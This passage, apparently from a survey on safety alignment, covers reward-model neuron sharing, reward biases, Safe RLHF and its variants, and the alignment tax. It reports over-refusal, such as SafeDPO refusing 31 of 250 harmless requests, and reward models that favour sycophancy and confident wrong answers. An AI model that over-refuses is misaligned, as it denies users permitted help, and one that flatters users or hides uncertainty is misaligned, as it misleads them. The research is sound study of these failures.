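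The next step was to compare the neurons selected in the helpful-only and harmless-only scorers. The overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was about 50%. Random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by about 30%, so much of the sharing is more than chance. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed scorers did far more damage than removing those specific to one aim:

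| Neurons removed from the mixed scorers | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared by both aims | −10.00 points | −4.40 points |
| Harmlessness only | −1.18 points | −0.76 points |
| Helpfulness only | 0.00 points | −0.83 points |

With an overlap of 50%, the shared group is about twice as large as either of the others. Its size can explain some of the difference on harmlessness tasks, but hardly a ratio of more than eight to one.

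Sharing neurons might not be a problem, and could even help, if both aims relied on the same information. To check this, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching, which copies activations from one network into another while it processes the same text. They patched the shared neurons of each mixed scorer with activations from the helpful-only scorer and, separately, from the harmless-only scorer. They gave a task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

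On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.500 for the shared neurons and +0.375 for randomly chosen ones. The two kinds of training had apparently given the same neurons conflicting roles. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.039 and +0.088, too close to zero to show much. The evidence for conflict therefore comes mainly from eight harmlessness tasks, most of which test refusal.

Ablation and patching change the network and measure the result, so they are better evidence of cause than a correlation would be. They show that the shared neurons affect the mixed scorers' choices, but not that sharing is why these scorers do worse than the single-aim ones. Testing that would require training a mixed scorer with separate neurons for helpfulness and harmlessness and seeing whether the performance gap disappears, which Tanwar and Atanasova leave to future work. The largest GPT-2 model is also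 an exception to the pattern, since ablation had little effect on it.

### Would larger scorers have the same problem?

In the SmolLM2 family, the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness shrank as model size increased. On held-out comparisons from HH-RLHF, the smallest reward model trained on both aims was right 64.4% of the time, about 6 points below reward models trained on one aim from the same base model. The largest was right 73.2% of the time, and the gap was only about 1 point. Accuracy at ranking refusals first for dangerous requests rose from 15% for the smallest to 69% for the largest. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, and the largest of them had one of the widest gaps.

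Anthropic's original experiments support the same conclusion across a much wider range of model sizes, with the largest model about 30 times the size of Tanwar and Atanasova's largest. Bai and colleagues also found that reward models trained on only one aim did worse than chance on the other. When they gave harmlessness errors ten times as much weight in the training loss, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that a reward model trained on both aims may first identify the kind of request and then score the answer accordingly, and that larger models are better at identifying the kind of request.

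Better data may matter as much as size. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter scorer on about 102,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF and another safety dataset, WildGuardMix. It was right 92.3% of the time on the safety part of RewardBench and 89.4% on the chat part. The safety part includes XSTest and the offensive and dangerous requests above, where the larger SmolLM2 mixed scorer did much worse overall. But their scorer started from a Llama model that had already been instruction-tuned, so its better results can't be attributed to the data alone.

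They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into more interpretable features, and found 32 features closely tied to safety. They then flipped the labels on the comparisons where these features differed most and trained new reward models on the altered data. The new models were much less safe, but their chat performance was almost unchanged. Safety and general quality are therefore at least partly separable in a small reward model, even if individual neurons serve both.

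Tanwar and Atanasova's results are best read as a detailed account of what can go wrong in small reward models trained on a dated dataset. They didn't train a policy with any of the 54 reward models, so it is also unknown how much the bias towards refusal would make a chatbot refuse too often.

### Measuring what the scores reward

Researchers can also find out what a reward model has learned by relating its scores to features of the text. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for two versions of a 435-million-parameter reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One version was trained on comparisons about summaries, web answers and general instructions, and the other on the same data plus HH-RLHF, so the difference between them reflects what HH-RLHF added.

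GPT-4 Turbo labelled every response in the dataset for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, which the paper calls spoiler features, were things the scorer might pick up by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. Revel and colleagues then fitted a linear regression:

score = prompt effect + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + …

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. Its coefficient β, called the feature imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds to the reward score when the other features stay the same. The prompt effect absorbs whatever the two responses to a prompt have in common.

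Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09, on a scale where scores ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model had therefore learned to reward harmlessness, though it still rewarded eloquence.

The paper's other main result is that, after training on HH-RLHF, the scorer disagreed with the human choice on 26% of the pairs, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. It was wrong both before and after training on 18% of pairs, and went from right to wrong on another 8%. (The abstract links the 26% to pairs on which GPT-4 disagreed with people, but the body of the paper calculates it over the whole dataset.) Overall agreement with people still rose from 57% to 74%.

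Noise in the labels explains at least part of the scorer's apparent "resistance" to human values. GPT-4 gave both responses the same helpfulness and harmlessness labels in 73% of pairs, and when Revel and colleagues checked by hand, they often couldn't tell the responses apart either. GPT-4 agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time where both versions of the scorer were wrong, compared with 86% where both were right. Anthropic's researchers matched the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so 74% may be close to the best any scorer could do on these data. GPT-4 and the scorer could also share the same mistakes, and some of the labels changed when a different language model did the labelling.

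A rewriting test gives clearer evidence of a flaw. When a small language model reworded 1% of the pairs while trying to keep their meaning, the reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features tested, only tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong answer rose by about 13% when the preferred response became less positive, and by about 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

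Newer reward models have similar weaknesses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including an OpenAssistant model of the kind Revel and colleagues studied and one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking. The OpenAssistant model favoured long answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, overcorrected and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a note of uncertainty. Removing a single direction from the network's activations reduced the length and uncertainty biases, but it didn't work for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. This suggests that some unwanted preferences are too entangled with the rest of the network to remove this way.

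### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models start out as language models, so some of their preferences may predate their training on human comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as the answer. They then used a word list from psychology to sort the results into agency (words about individual achievement, such as "success") and communion (words about relationships, such as "love").

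On 27 positively worded versions of the question, Llama-based scorers ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based scorers did, and Gemma-based scorers ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negatively worded versions, such as requests for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words, both before and after instruction tuning.

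The ten reward models differed in more than their base models, so the team also trained its own from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off without closing. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. That is more than twice the number of harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, though the amount needed for harmlessness could well differ.

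More training data didn't always close the gap between scorers built on different base models. Scorers built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, still differed from both Llama and Gemma scorers after training on 100,000 comparisons. Other researchers trained a pair of Llama and Gemma scorers on more than 630,000 comparisons, and the two still showed a striking gap. Their training objective included an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this term may have preserved the base model's values too.

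One-word answers are a narrow test, and scoring "freedom" above "love" doesn't make a reward model unsafe. The result still matters for safety because two teams could train on identical harmlessness data and get reward models with different values. The KL penalty won't reliably correct this, because it pulls the policy towards a reference model that has inherited values from its own pretraining.

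## Can safety be a limit instead of part of the score?

When helpfulness and safety are parts of one score, a very helpful answer can earn back what it loses by being harmful. The alternative is to measure harm separately and put a limit on it. The policy then has to be as helpful as it can while staying within the limit:

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

The reward is a helpfulness score. The cost comes from a second learned scorer, the cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher numbers.

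### How the multiplier enforces a limit

Because PPO needs a single number, the standard solution is to combine the reward and the limit in an expression called the Lagrangian:

L = average reward − λ × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier λ is zero or positive. Suppose an opponent chooses it to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the policy meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than set λ to zero, which leaves only the average reward. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the most helpful one that meets the limit.

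In practice, training alternates between the two sides. The policy takes a step to increase reward minus λ times cost, and then λ changes according to how the policy is doing. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, used this rule:

ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

The learning rate α sets how fast λ changes, and updating λ through its logarithm keeps it positive. The table uses invented costs and the settings from the last round of the experiment (a limit of −3, an α of 0.04 and a starting λ of 1).

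| Update | Average cost | Compared with the limit | λ before | λ after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 5 above | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 above | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| 3 | −5 | 2 below | 1.56 | 1.38 |
| 4 | −5 | 2 below | 1.38 | 1.23 |

Suppose that a dangerous answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. With λ at 1, the dangerous answer is worth 3 − 4 = −1 and the refusal 1 + 2 = 3, so training favours the refusal. With λ at 0.2, the dangerous answer is worth 2.2 and the refusal 1.4, so training favours the dangerous answer instead. The two are worth the same when λ is one third.

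At any moment, then, the policy is still maximising a weighted sum. All prompts also share the same weight, λ, so requests that no single weight can get right remain a problem. The advantage is that engineers can choose a limit on harm and let training find the weight needed to meet it.

### Safe RLHF

A limit is only useful if the cost scale has a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores lack. Dai and colleagues at Peking University solved this with extra labels. For the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, crowdworkers marked each answer safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm, and ranked pairs separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Separating the two questions made them more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when giving one overall preference.

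The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The cost model's loss has one term for the harmlessness ranking and one for each answer's safety label:

loss = −log sigmoid(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log sigmoid(s₁ × C₁) − log sigmoid(s₂ × C₂)

C₁ and C₂ are the two answers' costs, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. A harmful answer's label adds about 0.13 to the loss if the answer's cost is 2, and about 2.13 if it is −2. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. In the first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of answers as safe or unsafe, compared with 55.4% for a model trained only on the rankings. In the two later rounds, whose data included new adversarial prompts, the cost model's accuracy was about 85%.

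The team wanted to keep the cost of every response at or below zero, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

Training started from Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned Llama model that gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts. In each of three rounds, researchers collected new answers and human labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy with PPO. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers from the latest model and added the successful prompts to the next round's data. One of these prompts asked for a Python program that used race to decide whether someone was a good government official. Human labels and computing equipment cost about $190,000 in total.

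Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. In head-to-head comparisons, human judges rated Beaver-v3 higher by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

Dai and colleagues also trained policies with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one aim for the other, and even the intermediate weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the moving multiplier. This is surprising because a multiplier that settles ends up as a fixed weight. The benefit may come from changing the weight during training, or from a final value between the ones they tried.

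The gain in helpfulness is less certain than the gain in safety. The test prompts came largely from safety datasets and red-teaming, and the evaluation included no standard capability benchmarks. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran Safe RLHF themselves and had five people judge responses to 100 questions from a public PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Compared with the fine-tuned starting model, safety rose from 0.43 to 0.932, but helpfulness fell from 0.868 to 0.497. They attribute the disagreement with the original helpfulness result to different criteria. Their judges gave low helpfulness scores to safe answers to unsafe questions, so the drop doesn't show that the model became worse at ordinary tasks.

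### Replacing the moving multiplier with two steps

Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and a multiplier that changes during training. Language model outputs vary a lot from sample to sample, so estimates of the average cost are noisy and the multiplier can become unstable. SACPO (Wachi et al., 2024) avoids this by training first for helpfulness and then for safety.

The method relies on the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty. For reward minus λ times cost, that solution is:

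best policy ∝ reference model × e^(reward/β) × e^(−λ × cost/β)

The two exponentials multiply, so engineers can apply them one after the other. In the earlier example, suppose λ and β are both 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. Training for helpfulness makes the dangerous answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the refusal. Training for safety then multiplies that ratio by e⁻⁶, making the refusal about 55 times as likely as the dangerous answer. A single step with the combined scores would give the same result.

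Each step can use DPO or a similar method, with the helpful model from the first step serving as the reference model for the second. This removes the separate reward and cost models and most of the instability. But the equivalence is exact only if each step reaches its ideal solution, and the strength of the safety step no longer adjusts automatically, so someone has to choose it. In a variant called P-SACPO, engineers train a deliberately cautious model and average its weights with those of the helpful model. They can then try different strengths by changing the mixture, without training again.

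### Why a limit on the average can miss severe harm

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give a very harmful response. Suppose 99 of a policy's 100 responses have a cost of −5 and the other has a cost of 100. The average is −3.95, which meets a limit of −3. A second policy whose responses all have a cost of −2 would fail, even though none of its responses is harmful.

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to both Safe RLHF and SACPO. Its alternative, RSA, keeps SACPO's two steps but replaces some of the averages with risk measures that give more weight to bad outcomes. One is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases. Over the worst 5% of responses, CVaR is 16 for the first policy above and −2 for the second, which reverses their order. Another is the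 entropic risk measure, which exponentiates costs before averaging them, so large costs dominate.

RSA applies these measures at every token, the small unit of text that a language model produces at each step. This nesting, as Zhang and colleagues call it, lets the method respond to risk while a response is still being written. However, the loss that RSA minimises applies the risk measure to how far the new policy's token probabilities move from those of the helpful model. The training comparisons record which answer is less harmful, but not by how much. RSA can therefore discourage large departures from the helpful model more directly than it can discourage catastrophic content.

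The experiments don't settle whether RSA prevents rare disasters. When applied to Alpaca, RSA balanced helpfulness and safety better than Safe RLHF or SACPO, as judged by DeepSeek-R1. The evidence on rare harm is a set of plots showing more tightly grouped safety scores for RSA on 83 red-teaming prompts. That is far too few prompts to measure a failure that happens once in 10,000 responses.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, and tested how well it recognised unsafe behaviour in multi-turn interactions under injection attacks. SACPO raised the share of unsafe cases the model caught from 64% to 83%, but lowered the share of safe cases it cleared from 40% to 23%. RSA with CVaR raised both shares, to 81% and 49%. This is an improvement in judging others' conversations, but the test did not measure whether the model itself would refuse to cause harm.

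Kim and colleagues go further and return to the original aim of making every response safe. In theory, the best policy then gives unsafe responses a probability of zero. SafeDPO approximates this by editing the helpfulness comparisons before training:

1. If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
2. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
3. If both answers are unsafe, discard the pair.

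Training then proceeds as in DPO, with an optional margin that pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart. It needs no reward or cost model. The team compared the methods on XSTest.

| Method | Limit applies to | Safe responses to unsafe requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on harmlessness comparisons | No limit | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Average cost | 84.5% | 3.2% |
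| SACPO | Average cost | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | Every response | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO responded safely to all 200 unsafe requests but refused 31 of the 250 harmless ones, while Safe RLHF refused 8. A real network never gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so SafeDPO could still produce an unsafe one despite its perfect score. The limits on average cost brought only a small advantage over plain DPO on harmlessness comparisons, and Safe RLHF responded safely to just six more of the unsafe requests than plain DPO did.

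### When Safe RLHF made a model less safe

In a later comparison, Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with Safe RLHF and tested it on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer, rose from 7.50% before the training to 41.34% after it.

One possible cause is the starting model. Alpaca was unsafe, so the limit forced it to improve. Meta had already trained Llama3-8B-Instruct for safety, so it could begin well within the limit, which would make the multiplier λ fall. With α at 0.04, λ drops from 1 to about 0.09 after 50 updates if the average cost stays 5 points below the limit. In the earlier example, the dangerous answer scores higher than the refusal whenever λ is below one third. Training would therefore reward helpfulness almost regardless of harm, and the model could become less safe until it reached the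 limit.

The limit might take effect too late because it applies to the average cost. If half of a model's responses are harmful, with a cost of 5, and half are safe, with a cost of −5, the average is zero, which meets the limit from the first round of Safe RLHF. The KL penalty would resist a shift toward harmful answers, since the reference model is safe, but it might not be strong enough to prevent one.

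The setup could also explain the result. Dai and colleagues mixed reinforcement learning with continued supervised training on Alpaca's instruction data to limit the loss of existing skills. Using the same recipe on Llama 3 would train a newer, safer model to imitate older answers that weren't written for safety. Dai and colleagues also collected new labels and attacked their own model between rounds, so a single run on fixed data would be a weaker version of their method. A cost model trained on Alpaca's answers might also misjudge those of a more capable model.

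The evidence makes a general failure of the algorithm unlikely. Kim and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a fixed public dataset, and human judges found a large gain in safety, but their starting model was unsafe. This fits the idea that a safe starting model is part of the problem, though it doesn't rule out differences in the code, settings or test prompts. A direct test would train both kinds of model with the same code and record the average cost and λ throughout. If λ collapsed only for the safer model, the limit itself would be the likely cause. A simple remedy would then be to set the limit at the starting model's average cost, so that training couldn't make the model less safe than it was at the start.

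### Learning shared limits from a crowd

Simulated robots and games, where modern preference-based reinforcement learning began, remain useful for studying limits because a simulator can count every violation. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study people who want different things but agree on what is dangerous. For example, some drivers like to go fast and others slowly, but none wants to hit a pedestrian. Lin and Brown aim to learn the shared rule from these mixed preferences and apply it to a new task whose reward ignores safety.

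In Lin and Brown's model, each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared part that subtracts a penalty K for every unsafe step. Suppose a trajectory (one complete run of behaviour) has 10 steps and the personal part is always between −1 and 1 per step. The personal rewards of two trajectories can then differ by at most 20, so if K is greater than 20, everyone prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from these people will also rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one.

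The same reward model also learns people's tastes. Where people disagree, it must still produce one ranking, and those who supply more comparisons have more influence. A second theorem shows that the model's ranking matches one group's completely once that group supplies more than a certain share of the data. For a set of 100 trajectories, that share is 99%, because two different rankings always disagree about at least one pair of neighbours. But the reward can become biased long before that point. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the learned reward still ranked safe trajectories higher but overvalued behaviour that suited the majority. Adding this reward to a new task's reward can therefore steer the robot towards the wrong goal.

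Lin and Brown avoid this by combining behaviours instead of rewards. They first train a model to infer each person's hidden goal from their comparisons and to produce a skill that suits it, such as running slowly or running fast. A second policy then learns the new task using only that task's reward, but it is limited to choosing among these skills. Every skill should already avoid what the whole crowd considers unsafe, so combinations of them should be safe too.

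The tests used six simulated tasks, such as reaching a target or running without breaking a speed limit. The table gives averages when all groups supplied equal amounts of data. A reward of 1 equals that of a method that knows the true safety rule, and a cost of 1 equals that of a robot trained on the task alone.

| Training | Task reward | Safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
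| Task reward plus crowd reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward plus reward from safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Skills, learned with a reward model | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, learned directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.02 |

On average, the skills gave a better balance than the combined reward. The combined reward earned more with no violations on two of the six tasks, but on a simulated cheetah it earned only 0.44, against 0.92 and 0.96 for the two skill methods. When the groups were unequal, combined rewards did noticeably worse on average, while the skill methods barely changed. Safety-only comparisons were better still, which supports Safe RLHF's decision to ask about safety separately where possible.

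The "crowd" in these experiments was a set of formulas, so its members agreed perfectly about safety. When Lin and Brown flipped some labels at random, the robots became less safe, though task performance hardly changed. Real people would also disagree about what counts as dangerous. In a small language experiment with one query and three categories of response, the skill method avoided all harmful responses but earned a task reward of 0.75, compared with 0.95 for a policy trained on the task alone.

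### Asking people why

Another way to separate safety from taste is to ask people for their reasons. In *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers gave two rankings and a safety label. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, ask for one preference and a justification. Their method, DROPJ, also keeps the training itself safe, since a self-driving car shouldn't have to crash to learn that crashing is bad. It has four steps:

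1. Learn a simulator from recordings of past driving.
2. Have a person drive in the simulator for a few minutes, including into danger.
3. Show a person pairs of short clips from these drives, ask which is better and whether safety was the reason, and train a reward model on the answers.
4. Put the car on the real track, where it uses the simulator to try out possible actions and follows the plan with the highest predicted reward.

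The justification changes how strongly a preference counts. In an example from Kazantzidis and colleagues, the training label is 0.75 if a person prefers the first clip for an ordinary reason, such as faster progress, and 1 if the second clip is unsafe. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a gap of about 1.1 points between the clips' total rewards best matches a label of 0.75. No finite gap matches a label of 1, so training keeps pushing the unsafe clip's reward down. Different kinds of justification can also have different weights, for example if people care more about avoiding other cars than about staying off the grass.

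The team tested DROPJ with real users on a car-racing game and a harder version with potholes and other cars. The car received only images, not the game's own score, which the researchers used for evaluation. Having a person drive in the simulator to produce clips greatly reduced the computation needed for training compared with other methods, and preferences led to better driving than other kinds of feedback. Safety justifications could make the car significantly safer, or safer in the respect users emphasised, but they sometimes worsened performance or another aspect of safety. The justifications only change the reward and don't impose a limit, so enough progress along the track can still outweigh briefly driving across the grass.

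## What is an alignment tax, and must it be paid?

A policy can satisfy a safety score or a limit on harm and still come out of training worse at mathematics or programming. This loss is called the alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) measured it for an unusually simple alignment method, a prompt. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, with an assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate. The team tested language models of various sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, with and without the prompt.

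On two programming tests, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On LAMBADA, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but changing the passages' formatting affected scores much more. So even though each model's weights were the same with and without the prompt, the size and sign of the tax depended on the model and the test. Askell and colleagues also warn that stronger alignment methods might reduce capability more than a prompt does.

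### Three kinds of cost

Some writers use the term more broadly. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Alignment Tax* includes extra developer time and computation as well as lost performance. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separated these costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022):

- A performance tax is a loss of performance compared with an unaligned model.
- A development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
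- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, and about three by the end of 2022.

Leike also suggests expressing the performance tax as extra computation. If an aligned model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer to match the unaligned one, the tax is 100%. (He puts the tax for making four attempts on 10% of tasks at 40%, but it should be 30%, because the first attempt isn't extra.) He thinks even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. For AI systems that do alignment research, he thinks using ten or even a hundred times as much computation could be acceptable.

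A performance tax can be negative. In OpenAI's human evaluations, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a significant tax, once expected, looks increasingly unlikely. In its authors' survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% disagreed that alignment work and capability work are mutually exclusive. That is evidence about opinion and doesn't show how any particular kind of training affects performance.

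From here on, "alignment tax" means lost capability compared with a stated reference model, and "safety tax" means the same loss when the training is for safety.

### Before and after what?

The usual measure is a subtraction:

alignment tax = score before − score after

An alignment tax is measured by comparing scores before and after safety training, but it is hard to decide which model counts as "before". The formula in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the safety-trained model's score from the pretrained model's, so a positive result is a loss. The paper's experiments, however, start from Llama and Qwen models that Meta and Alibaba had already instruction-tuned. The choice of starting model can greatly change the measured tax.

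| Reference model | Its score | Alignment tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 50 | −10 |
| Instruction-tuned model, before safety training | 62 | 2 |
| Model given the same training without the safety part | 64 | 4 |

Compared with the pretrained model, safety training appears to add 10 points, but instruction tuning produced that gain. This comparison suits Leike's commercial question of whether customers would rather have the aligned model or the raw one, but it is weak evidence about the effect of safety training. Pretrained models are also hard to test fairly because they may not treat a question as something to answer.

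The instruction-tuned model is a better reference and is usually available, but the later training may also have taught useful things. In the example, that training would have raised the score from 62 to 64 if nobody had added safety, so comparing against the instruction-tuned model measures only half of the loss.

The third comparison isolates the effect of safety training by including a policy trained only for helpfulness, as OpenAI did in its tests of Rule-Based Rewards. It requires a second training run with the same number of steps as the first. Otherwise, removing the safety examples also shortens the training, and the difference in scores reflects both changes.

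### Other ways to get the wrong answer

Sun and colleagues list possible causes of a measured tax besides real interference between safety and capability, including the choice of data, optimiser settings, badly calibrated refusals and sensitive benchmarks.

When a model refuses questions, its lower score can easily be mistaken for lost knowledge. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 chemistry questions correctly. After safety training, it knows just as much but refuses 40 questions at random, including 28 it would have answered correctly. Its score falls from 70% to 67.2%, although it still correctly answers 70% of the questions it attempts. Users who needed those 28 answers are worse off, but engineers would fix this by correcting the refusals, not by restoring knowledge. Reporting only the accuracy on attempted questions would also be misleading, because a model could raise it by refusing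 hard questions.

A test can also be too easy to reveal a loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of problems with evaluation, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them, meaning that the best models' scores were bunched together. If a model scores 97% both before and after safety training, it may still have lost ability on harder problems that the test doesn't contain, so the equal scores don't rule out an alignment tax.

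Chance can also create the appearance of a tax. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a measured tax of 1 point could easily be noise. Giving both models the same questions reduces this error, but not the variation between training runs, since the same recipe with a different random seed produces a slightly different model. Measuring that variation requires several runs, and many papers report only one. In the wider literature, of 445 benchmark articles in a review that Ulurmak and Kurban cite, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

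Finally, two methods may have moved their policies by different amounts. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so a policy at a divergence of 16 may have moved twice as far as one at 4. If both moved in the same direction, the one that moved farther would show about twice the tax, and its method would look worse only because it was trained further. A fair comparison matches the divergence or plots capability against it. It should also include how much safety each method gained, because a method that changed nothing would have no tax.

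### Safety and capability as directions

Better measurement would show how large the tax is in a given case, but not whether it was avoidable. In 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* described trade-offs between safety and performance as poorly understood. Young (2026) offers a mathematical account of the tax in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*

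At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, some concepts correspond to directions in this space. Young assumes that safety is one of these concepts. A capability's direction is the one in which the score for that capability rises fastest.

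Alignment training shifts the activations. The shift can't be longer than a budget B, which stands for the KL penalty. The safety gain, dS, is how far the shift goes along the safety direction, and the capability change, dC, is how far it goes along the capability direction. If a is the angle between the two directions, the largest possible safety gain for a given capability change is:

dS = dC × cos(a) + sin(a) × √(B² − dC²)

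The formula comes from splitting the shift into two parts. One part runs along the capability direction and has length dC. The other is at right angles to it and, by Pythagoras, has a length of at most √(B² − dC²). The safety direction has a component of cos(a) along the capability direction and a component of sin(a) at right angles to it. Multiplying each part of the shift by the matching component of the safety direction and adding the results gives the safety gain.

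Young calls cos²(a) the alignment tax rate. With several capabilities, the rate is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space spanned by the capability directions. A rate of 0 means safety is at right angles to capability, so training can use the whole budget, B, on safety without affecting capability. If capability must stay unchanged, the largest safety gain is B × √(1 − rate).

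### Why the tax rate can't tell a cost from a benefit

The table applies the formula with B = 1. The last two columns show what happens if training pursues only safety, using the whole budget along the safety direction.

| Angle | Tax rate | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Largest safety gain | Capability change at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.866 | 1 | +0.5 |
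| 90° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.866 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The rate is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°, and the safety available with capability unchanged is also the same at both angles. But pursuing safety alone raises capability by 0.5 at 60° and lowers it by 0.5 at 120°. The rate doesn't distinguish the gain from the loss because squaring the cosine removes its sign. It measures how strongly safety and capability are linked, but predicting a loss also requires the sign of the cosine.

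In the paper's formula, an angle of 0° gives dS = dC, so a gain in safety brings an equal gain in capability. Capability falls by as much as safety rises only at 180°, where dS = −dC. This contradicts Young's description of an angle near zero as the "entangled regime", the hard problem in which any safety gain reduces capability by nearly as much. The description would fit if the direction stood for danger and training moved away from it, but the paper defines a safety gain as movement *along* the safety direction. The paper's "negative tax" result, in which improving a capability that points towards safety helps to improve safety, also agrees with the formula and conflicts with the description.

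With the sign restored, the theory gives fairly good reason to hope that the tax can be avoided. Below 90°, there is no tax. Between 90° and 180°, engineers can avoid losing capability by accepting a smaller safety gain. If they do give up capability, each further loss adds less safety. At 120°, giving up the first 0.1 of capability adds 0.046 to the safety gain, while going from a loss of 0.4 to a loss of 0.5 adds only 0.006. Every safety gain requires a capability loss only at exactly 180°.

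Holding capability fixed isn't always wise either. Gradient projection, which removes the part of a safety update that would affect capability, is designed to achieve the 0.866 in the table. At 120° this avoids a loss of capability, but at 60° it would forgo both the rest of the safety gain and an improvement in capability.

### Two safety aims at once

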